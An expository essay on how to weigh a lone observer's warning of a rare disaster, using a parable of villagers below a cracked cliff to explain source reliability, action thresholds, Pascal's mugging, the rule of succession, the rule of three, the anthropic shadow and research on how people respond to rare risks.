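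Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested the loss and recovery of trust more closely, using warnings of a stock-market crash. They told 100 people that the chance of a crash in any six months had historically been 5 per cent. Participants then read, one at a time, that three economists were completely certain a crash was coming. After the first economist's prediction, belief in the crash rose but trust in him fell. Trust in him recovered as the others agreed. Average belief in the crash went from 29 per cent at the start to 65 per cent after all three predictions. It then dropped to 32 per cent if participants learned that the economists had all attended the same bad school, or to 55 per cent if the school was a good one.

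*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) reports the same loss and recovery of trust in two more experiments. Participants also took a shared school into account when they did not know how good it was. These results support the direction of the revisions rather than their size. Participants had put the chance of the crash at around 30 per cent, despite the historical figure of 5 per cent, so the economists were predicting something that participants thought doubtful but not almost unheard-of.

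A hearer who uses either model trusts a speaker less for contradicting the hearer's opinion, even though that opinion may be wrong. This weakness matters a great deal to a lone observer. Merdes and colleagues call it a bootstrapping problem and argue, partly from simulations, that neither model solves it. It is why the villagers think worse of Nuñez each time he says something true about the sky.

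Bovens and Hartmann's randomizer is also a poor model of a crank. If each of the randomizer's statements is random and independent of the last, Nuñez could raise the probability of a slide from 8 to about 49 per cent just by giving the warning twice, because a randomizer would probably have changed his story. Real cranks repeat themselves very consistently, so a hearer should learn little from the repetition.

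### When the argument itself may be flawed

Even a speaker who deserves complete trust may have reasoned badly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a hearer needs is

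P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

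It is fair to assume that experts go wrong at least one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors also occur when the stakes are high and the science is good. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

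The chance of a mistake in the reasoning matters most when the estimated probability is very small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce a disastrous black hole. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so the number is mainly the probability of disaster if the physics is right.

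The same formula limits how far a confident warning should move belief. Suppose Nuñez reasons from the crack that the cliff has a 99 per cent chance of falling, but there is a 30 per cent chance that he has misunderstood how rock behaves, in which case the chance of a fall is the usual 1 in 1,000. The villagers should then put the chance of a fall at about 69 per cent, and refining the same argument cannot raise it much above 70. The formula also limits how sure the elders can be that the mountain will hold. Even if their account of the world rules out a collapse, the probability of one is at least the chance that the account is wrong multiplied by the chance of a collapse if it is.

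Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. Mangano and Steven Giddings do this in a safety analysis of the collider, giving three arguments that would all have to fail for a disaster to happen. The first is that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, the holes should also keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would have been producing similar ones harmlessly for a long time. If that is wrong too, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars shows that such holes cannot consume a planet quickly.

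### The probability at which to leave

What to do depends on the stakes as well as on belief. Let C be what the villagers would lose by taking precautions and L the loss those precautions would avert. If they leave, they lose C whether or not the cliff falls. If they stay, they lose L with probability *p*, an expected loss of *p* × L. Leaving is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than C/L, the action threshold. L includes only what leaving would save, so it excludes the houses, which falling rock would bury whether or not anyone was inside.

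Suppose a week on the far side of the valley does the villagers 1 unit of harm, and being at home when the slide comes would do them 100. They should then leave if the chance of a slide is above 1 per cent. At 8 per cent, they may be right to disbelieve Nuñez, since the cliff will probably hold, but they would still be wrong to stay. About eleven in every twelve such departures will prove unnecessary, which may make people trust him less, but the twelve together do 12 units of harm and prevent about 100.

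If Nuñez warns in half of all quiet weeks, however, the probability of disaster after his warning is 0.2 per cent, and the villagers can reasonably stay. Leaving becomes the better choice if he warns in fewer than about 9 per cent of quiet weeks. The elders therefore only have to agree on whether his false-alarm rate is above that threshold, not on whether he is ill, though they have to estimate the rate without seeing what he sees.

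Rough figures are often good enough when nobody has precise ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), discussing warnings about artificial intelligence, argues that risk management usually has to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares these warnings with the ones that Roger Boisjoly and other engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The villagers should still leave even if the false-alarm rate were eight times their estimate of 1 per cent.

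Rough figures help less when the result depends on a probability that nobody can estimate. Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the collider, counting the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths. Expected deaths would stay below 1,000 only if the probability of disaster was under about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

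Ord and colleagues admitted that they had very little idea how likely disaster would be if the argument for the Large Hadron Collider's safety were flawed. Most errors in such an argument would not make the collider dangerous, and a physicist who put the probability of disaster given a flaw at one in a million would find the risk comfortably acceptable. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this does not settle the dispute, because Ord and colleagues also thought harm very unlikely.

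### Pascal's mugging

The action threshold falls as the possible loss grows, and a speaker can claim a loss of any size. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

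Yudkowsky worried about a formal way of setting priors that makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a few symbols to the program can vastly increase the number of victims it describes, so the stakes can grow much faster than the prior shrinks. With these priors, whatever sum someone demands, a large enough threat makes paying the better choice.

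The name "Pascal's mugging" alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet at almost any odds. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger offers Pascal a reward instead of threatening him. He promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Even if Pascal puts the chance of this at one in ten quadrillion, the expected gain is a hundred happy days.

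Hardly anyone thinks that Pascal should pay, but people disagree about why. The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the prior of any hypothesis that puts one person in a position to affect an enormous number of others, since very few people can be in such a position. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky replied that this "leverage penalty" could also lead people to dismiss hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention. A person could instead hold that any loss can matter only so much, which would stop the threshold falling to zero, but a billion further deaths would then count for almost nothing near that limit.

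*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends ignoring the tiniest chances, arguing that they violate an assumption implicit in expected utility theory, but acknowledges that the cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and the two discuss how much this would help him plan for future muggers.

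Another reply is to decide in advance never to give in to threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this policy deals with Yudkowsky's mugger but not with Bostrom's, who is offering a trade. This policy also gives no reason to ignore Nuñez, who is not threatening anyone. Paying a mugger may encourage others, but leaving the valley will not make the cliffs less stable.

Ord and colleagues considered a related objection, that if no argument for safety is certain, even dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They replied that since there is no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two expected losses cancel. Pascal can similarly say that, for all he knows, some other stranger with magic powers will reward him for keeping his wallet. If he has no more reason to believe in one stranger than in the other,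 the mugger's offer gives him no net reason to pay. But the two possibilities must cancel very exactly, because with stakes this large the slightest difference in probability would decide whether he should pay.

Nothing balances Nuñez's warning in this way, because the villagers have no reason to think that leaving would bring another landslide down on them. The mugger would probably tell the same story whether or not he had magic powers, so his story has a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely change Pascal's opinion. Nuñez is ninety times more likely to warn when a slide is coming than when it is not. He also cannot raise the stakes by claiming that more lives are at risk, because the villagers know how many people live in the valley. If he answered each objection by multiplying the number of predicted deaths, they would have good reason to start treating his warning like the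 mugger's story.

An 8 per cent chance is also far higher than the probabilities in the thought experiment. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* objects that people misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. Some people use the term against warnings about artificial intelligence, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities claimed in those warnings are far from tiny.

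However, a plausible story can still be a Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who persuades his victim to consider buying him a pint by appealing to realistic facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it. But a warning isn't always a mugging just because the probability is very small. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, and governments spend large sums on assessing the danger. Astronomers can search for asteroids and calculate their paths, which may raise or lower the estimate, whereas the mugger can only promise Pascal more days of life if he objects that the chance is too small.

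## When the absence of past disasters is evidence of safety

How seriously the villagers should take Nuñez depends heavily on the prior probability that a cliff will fall, and the obvious way to estimate it is from the past. As far as anyone in the valley knows, no cliff has ever fallen, so an elder might argue that none will. People reason like this whenever they cross a familiar bridge, and they are usually right that it will hold.

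By Bayes' rule, a record without disasters is evidence against a danger only to the extent that the danger would likely have caused a disaster by now. Suppose the elders are undecided between two hypotheses: that the cliff cannot fall, and that it has the same chance, p, of falling every year. If it cannot fall, n years in a row without a fall are certain. If it can, the probability of those n years is (1 − p)^n.

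If the cliff had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would stand for fifty years about 60 per cent of the time. Elders who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should lower the probability of the dangerous one only from 50 to 38 per cent. If the chance were 10 per cent each year, the cliff would last fifty years only about 0.5 per cent of the time, and they should almost entirely reject the dangerous hypothesis.

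Suppose an earthquake cracked the cliff a month ago, and we want to know whether it is now dangerous. The years before the earthquake would have been just as quiet whether or not the crack made the cliff dangerous, so they have a likelihood ratio of one and leave the odds unchanged. Only the month since the earthquake is evidence, and it is weak evidence, because a cliff with a 10 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through a month.

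The villagers' record is longer than fifty years. It covers fourteen generations, which is 350 years at twenty-five years per generation. The earlier calculation used a prior of a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cliff would fall in any given week. A cliff with that chance of falling would last 350 years about once in 80 million times. The villagers could reasonably use that prior only if they thought something about the cliff had recently changed.

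### Laplace's rule and Price's million tosses

In practice the elders have no idea what p is, so they cannot narrow it down to two hypotheses. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814, offers a way to reason from a record without knowing the underlying chance. It begins with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. If both balls are white, this result was certain, and if only one is, it had a probability of 1/4. Laplace treats the two possibilities as equally likely beforehand, so they now have probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that a third draw is white is then 4/5 + (1/5 × 1/2), or 9/10.

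For an event with an unknown chance, Laplace does the same with every value of p from 0 to 1, treating them all as equally likely at the start. The probability that trial n + 1 is quiet, after n quiet trials, is the average of (1 − p)^(n+1) over all those values divided by the average of (1 − p)^n. These averages are 1/(n + 2) and 1/(n + 1), so the result is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that the event happens next time is

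1/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which Laplace applied to the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. The naturalist Buffon had put the chance of its failing to rise at one in 2^n, where n is the number of days so far. For Laplace's number of days, 2^n has more than half a million digits. But one in 2^n is the chance of n sunrises in a row if each were a coin toss, not the chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow.

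If the villagers count in weeks, they have 18,200 weeks without a slide, and the rule gives a 1 in 18,202 chance of one in the next week. Nuñez's warning, with its likelihood ratio of 90, raises this to only about 0.5 per cent, which is below the 1 per cent at which leaving became worthwhile. If the rule applies, a long record without slides can therefore outweigh even a good witness's warning.

The rule of succession also applies to Price's solid, which had landed on the same face a million times. Earman notes that the rule gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 that it lands on that face on the next throw. But even after a million such throws, Price thought it very likely that the solid would eventually land on another face.

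The mathematics supports him if every value of p is equally likely at the start. After n quiet trials, the probability that the next r are also quiet is (n + 1)/(n + r + 1). After a million identical throws, the chance of a second million is about one half, and the chance of an endless run is zero. By the same reasoning, a valley that has gone 350 years without a slide has about an even chance of going another 350. A long quiet record can therefore be strong evidence that a disaster will not happen tomorrow, yet no evidence that it will never happen.

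Earman points out that Price's stronger claim depends on the starting assumption. Somebody who starts by giving even a small probability to the hypothesis that the other faces can never come up will become more confident of it with every throw that shows the same face, and almost certain after enough throws. The elders may likewise have a reason to think that a cliff of this sort cannot fall, but they cannot get that reason from the record alone.

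### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. When keyhole surgery was spreading in the 1990s, some claimed series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

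The 3 comes from the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out a death rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The villagers can likewise rule out a constant risk above about 0.9 per cent a year.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists inject to make organs show up on a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the new dye's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old dye, so the clean record does not show that the new dye is safer. The old dye would also have about a 78 per cent chance of causing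 no reactions in 167 patients.

Winkler and colleagues argue that a doctor should also use what was known beforehand. If the new dye is probably about as dangerous as the old one, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that it is more than five times worse, then after 167 clean cases the expected risk is 0.022 per cent and the upper limit is 0.11 per cent. Treating every possible risk as equally likely at the start would mean assuming a 50 per cent chance that the dye harms more than half of all patients, which no radiologist believes. The choice of prior matters a great deal when no harm has been observed, though it hardly matters once there are many cases of harm.

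They also warn against using the upper limit because it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. By the rule of three, the test's false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 4,333, which would give Casey a less than 2 per cent chance of having the disorder. After consulting medical experts, they put their best estimate of the rate at 1 in 14,000, which gives her a 5.3 per cent chance. Exaggerating the false-alarm rate therefore makes the danger look smaller. An audience would make the same mistake if it assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a lone observer who had never raised a false alarm.

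### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that each trial has the same chance as the last and that the trials are independent. Laplace knew his rule depended on this. He wrote that if the players change the coin before every throw, past throws can't help predict future ones. He also thought his odds on the sunrise were far too low for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise, since such a person can rely on that knowledge instead of a count of past days.

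The best-known example of the assumption failing comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day and then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that a subtler idea of how far nature repeats itself would have helped the chicken. After a hundred days, the rule of succession puts the chance of a morning without food at 1 in 102. That estimate falls each day, while the real danger grows as the chicken gets fatter. The feeding was also no evidence of whether the man meant to keep the chicken or eat it, because he would have fed it either way.

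A woman of ninety has survived nearly 33,000 nights, but her chance of dying tonight is well above 1 in 33,000 because the risk of death rises with age. Some natural dangers build up in the same way. If water has been seeping behind the rock of a cliff for centuries, the cliff is more likely to fall in its 351st year than in its first, even though the rule of succession would lower the estimated risk after each quiet year.

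Even a small chance that conditions have changed can affect the villagers' decision. Suppose they think there is one chance in five that Nuñez is right about the crack, and that a cracked cliff has a 10 per cent chance of falling this week. The probability of a slide this week is then at least 2 per cent, however long the uncracked cliff has stood. More centuries without a slide would lower the estimated risk from an uncracked cliff, which is already tiny, but would not change the 2 per cent. An elder who thinks that figure is too high has to argue that Nuñez is less likely to be right about the crack, or that a cracked cliff is less likely to fall.

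### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

A landslide that killed everyone in the valley would leave no one there to remember it. So any community that can look back on its history will find that no disaster has ever wiped it out, whether such disasters are common or rare. The absence of past disasters therefore seems worthless as evidence about the worst dangers.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate the risk of natural disasters that could end humanity, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, because they cannot find evidence of past disasters that would have prevented them from existing. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck within the last million years, nobody would be here to find its crater. They call the range of past events hidden in this way the anthropic shadow.

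In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, an enormous eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in any million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Half of all such periods pass without an eruption, and another 5 per cent contain one that people survive. Survivors will therefore find an eruption in only 5 of every 55 periods, or one in eleven. If they take that as the true chance, their estimate will be too low by a factor of 5.5. This error grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events certain to kill everyone.

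In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) agrees that survivors are likely to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but he rejects the conclusion drawn from this. Their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

To see the cancellation, suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They wonder whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

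| Probability of the evidence | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 9.9% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Given survival, finding a single eruption is about four times more probable if the chance of an eruption is the higher one, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But survival is about 280 times more probable if the chance is the lower one, 1/11. Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as if the eruptions had been harmless.

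A defender of the anthropic shadow might reply that survivors cannot count their own survival as evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. Similarly, if Sarah's net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish gives her no reason to think the pond has no small ones. Thomas answers that this depends on how she got the net. If someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one.

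Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who has watched the Earth from safety and would have survived to see its destruction. She can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence, and it is hard to see why being on Earth should make it worthless. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how people should reason from facts about their own existence, and that he takes a side in his analysis. But the shadow argument works only if survival is no evidence at all, which is harder to accept than anything Thomas assumes.

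The dispute affects the safety case for particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that collisions more energetic than any planned experiment had occurred naturally for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues objected that nobody could have survived to observe such destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, avoided this problem by using the date the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could prevent it. The Earth formed late, so such disasters are probably rare, averaging at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas replies that the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang without such a disaster give a stronger limit of 4.5 billion years at the same level of confidence. This limit also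 comes from the rule of three, since 13.7 divided by 3 is about 4.5.

Survivorship can still mislead people who choose their sample badly. Thomas describes a researcher who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. The finding is worthless because he looked only for people who were still alive. If he had chosen ten young people at random and found them all alive at 100, that would have been impressive. Similarly, Nuñez could learn little about deadly rock slides by visiting ten inhabited valleys and asking whether a slide had ever killed everyone there.

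Even without an anthropic shadow, a record of survival is evidence only about dangers that existed during the period it covers. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on humanity's survival for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is a million times more probable if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. But the estimate is only for natural risks. Nearly all of those years passed before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, so they are no evidence about nuclear war.

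### Two meanings of "no evidence"

The elders can truthfully say there is no evidence of a crack in the cliff, whether a party has climbed up and checked every ledge without finding one or nobody has ever gone up to look.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of safety the more likely it was to find the danger. Suppose the elders think there is a 10 per cent chance that the cliff has a crack, and they send up a party that would find a crack four times in five. If the party finds nothing, the odds of a crack fall from 1:9 to 0.2:9, a probability of about 2 per cent. The probability stays at 10 per cent if they send nobody, or if any crack would be near the top and the party searches only the foot of the cliff, however carefully.

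*Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglary. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, burglary there is at least rare, assuming they are telling the truth. The same answer from 10 per cent of residents is much weaker evidence. When a medical trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A listener who doesn't understand a danger can still ask similar questions of anyone who says there is no evidence of it.

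If nobody knows how the rock in a cliff behaves, nobody can say that it will hold. Some people even treat this ignorance as reassuring. An elder might say that there is no need to move because nobody can say the cliff will fall. But suppose the elders think it equally likely that the chance of a slide this week is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. Their overall probability should be the average, about 5 per cent, which is more than enough reason to leave. To stay reasonably, they would need to learn that the lower figure was correct.

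The opposite error is to treat a danger as likely because nobody has ruled it out. People can make this error with the rule of three by treating its upper limit as an estimate. Drug regulators recommend the rule for assigning a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a medicine goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make these effects seem more common than they are. If a trial of 300 people found no case, the limit is 1 in 100, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. The rule of succession does worse when there is no record at all, because it gives a probability of one half to anything nobody has tried.

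There are also too many unrefuted dangers for all of them to be likely. If a hundred prophets each name a different night for the final destruction of the valley, at most one can be right, so the average probability of their predictions is at most 1 per cent. The villagers may be unable to refute any of them, but they need some positive reason to believe a particular prophet before they leave.

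## How people judge dangers they have never met

Most people judge a danger by what has happened to them or by what they have read or heard. These two ways of learning can lead to opposite choices about the same risk.

### Learning about a risk by trying it

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared choices based on descriptions with choices based on experience in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half the students read each gamble's possible results and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press showed a random result from one of the gambles, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real.

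One problem resembled the villagers' choice between a small certain loss and a possible disaster. The students could lose 3 points for certain, at two cents a point, or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Only 36 per cent of those who read the description took the risk, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned from the buttons. The button group also seemed to give less weight to a rare gain. When the students could have 3 points for certain or a 10 per cent chance of winning 32, 20 per cent of the button group took the chance, compared with 48 per cent of the readers. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience act as if rare events were rarer than they are.

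Much of this comes from small samples. The students typically pressed only about 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. If an event has probability p on each try, the chance of never meeting it in n tries is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for n quiet years in the valley.

| Chance of the event on each try | Never met in 10 tries | Never met in 50 tries | Never met in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
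| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

On average across the problems, 78 per cent of the students saw the rare result less often than expected from its true probability, and this affected their choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all twelve students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with only six of the thirteen who had seen it at least as often as expected.

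Small samples also make a few people too fearful. Someone who takes a 1 per cent risk ten times and is unlucky once has seen it go wrong 10 per cent of the time. Most of an audience may therefore be too calm about a rare danger, while the one member who has experienced it is too alarmed. A lone observer whose fear comes from a single landslide in another valley could be overestimating the danger for this reason.

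### How much is chance

Psychologists disagreed about whether small samples were the whole explanation. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Hertwig and colleagues thought this was true only for risks people read about, and that choices based on experience needed a different theory.

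Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the same data and found that most of the choices fitted prospect theory after all, if they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates were very close to the frequencies the students had seen. These students had met too few of the rare events, but they were not forgetting or discounting the ones they had met.

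Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error did not fully explain the results. The largest body of evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average difference between the two ways of learning was about 10 percentage points, much smaller than in the 2004 experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one, and almost disappeared when both options were risky.

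Small samples were the largest cause. When people decided for themselves when to stop, at least one possible result never appeared in 36 per cent of trials. But when Wulff and colleagues included only trials in which people had seen results at close to their true frequencies, they still found a difference in five of the six problems with enough data.

Another possible cause is that people give more weight to what they saw most recently, which seldom includes a rare event. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted the final choice 75 per cent of the time and the first half only 59 per cent. Later results are mixed. Of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues counted, ten found this effect, nine found no effect and two found the opposite.

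### When a warning contradicts experience

People who receive a warning often have their own experience to weigh against it. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents may know only that figure, while a doctor knows it too but has probably vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. The villagers are more like the doctor, because they have Nuñez's description of the danger but have also slept safely below the cliff all their lives.

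Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether a warning works less well on people who have already had safe experience. Volunteers chose a hundred times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing them 15 dollars. The experimenters warned all the volunteers of this exact chance, half of them before they began and the rest after fifty choices. They told the second group that the warning had been true from the start.

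In one version, with 67 volunteers, the screen showed what both buttons would have paid each time, so people in both groups saw the same results. Over the last fifty choices, those with the early warning pressed the risky button 53 per cent of the time, and those with the late warning 80 per cent. The researchers left out the few people who saw the 15-dollar loss. Because this might have distorted the comparison, they ran another version, with 46 volunteers, that postponed any losses until the end so that nobody had to be left out. The figures in that version were 46 and 71 per cent.

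By Bayes' rule, the order of the warning and the safe results should not matter. Barron and colleagues attribute 10 to 30 per cent of the effect of the order to habit, since people who had been pressing the risky button tended to keep pressing it. They attribute the rest to people giving a warning more weight when it is the first thing they learn.

The experiment shows that safe experience weakens people's response to a warning, but not that the volunteers who kept pressing the risky button after a late warning chose badly. That button paid about 11.5 cents on average, more than the safe one, so anyone who cared only about average winnings should have pressed it every time.

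The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. After American regulators ordered a prominent warning on the stomach drug cisapride, its use fell by 17 per cent among new patients but rose by 2 per cent among existing ones. Barron and colleagues describe such cases as suggestive rather than conclusive, because experienced and inexperienced people may differ in other ways. In this case, existing patients may have had good reason to think the drug helped them.

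Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, suggest that safe experience also helps explain why nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius. They stay despite dire warnings from volcanologists and offers of cash to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never seen it erupt. This explanation is plausible, but leaving a home and a job for good is a far bigger sacrifice than giving up three cents. Some residents may believe the volcanologists and have decided to stay anyway.

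### Flood insurance

The United States is a good place to study how people respond to a rare danger whose risk they can look up. Public maps show the flood risk of each property, and the government sets the price of flood insurance and does not raise it for homes that have flooded. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used records of insurance policies and 643 large floods to study when people bought flood insurance.

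The share of people with insurance in a flooded community rose by as much as 9 per cent and then began to fall. After nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who used the whole record since 1958, their estimates did not rise and fall the way insurance did.

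Homeowners seem to make little use of information about floods that happened decades ago, even when a map summarizes it. Gallagher (2014) contrasts this with a study of a cluster of cancer cases, in which people did seem to use all the information they had. He points out that the cancer cases all occurred within three years, whereas past floods go back several decades.

Fear of floods can fade in a town even if every resident who lived through one remembers it, because people move house and newcomers may count only the floods that have happened since they arrived. Gallagher could not see which homeowners had dropped their policies, but he found that insurance take-up fell back to its old level faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones.

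Long after a disaster, nobody living in the area has experienced it. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of major floods in nearly 1,300 settlements, which found that people moved back towards the river in the second generation.

People also respond to disasters that happen to others. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded communities did. They responded just as strongly when the flooded area had a very different history of floods from their own, which made its flood a poorer guide to their own risk. Seeing a disaster on the news evidently persuades some people whom a flood map does not.

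Experiencing an imaginary disaster may also prepare people for a real one. Cai and Song (2015), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions*, played insurance games with farmers and then offered them real weather insurance. The games raised purchases by 46 per cent, but they did not make the farmers think a disaster was more likely or make them more averse to risk. Telling farmers the probability of a disaster also strongly affected their purchases. When farmers both played the games and heard the probability, the probability had more effect than the games.

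This last result suggests that experience does not always influence people more than a description does. But the farmers had experienced disasters only in a game, and the number they heard did not contradict their own past the way Nuñez's warning contradicts the villagers'.

### A room filling with smoke

People also judge a danger by watching how others react. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. When students were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, within about two minutes according to Gizmodo. When three students shared the room, somebody reported it in only three groups out of eight. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, 10 per cent reported it. The rest stayed in the room, waving the smoke away from their faces and rubbing their eyes.

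If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance that all three would fail to report it was 0.25^3, or less than 2 per cent. In fact, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would hardly ever produce that result.

Latané and Darley thought that people who see others looking relaxed are less likely to interpret smoke as dangerous. Another explanation is that people suspect a fire but are afraid of looking foolish. The two can reinforce each other. Each student hides some worry, looks to see whether anyone else is worried, and sees two people who look calm because they are hiding their worry too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

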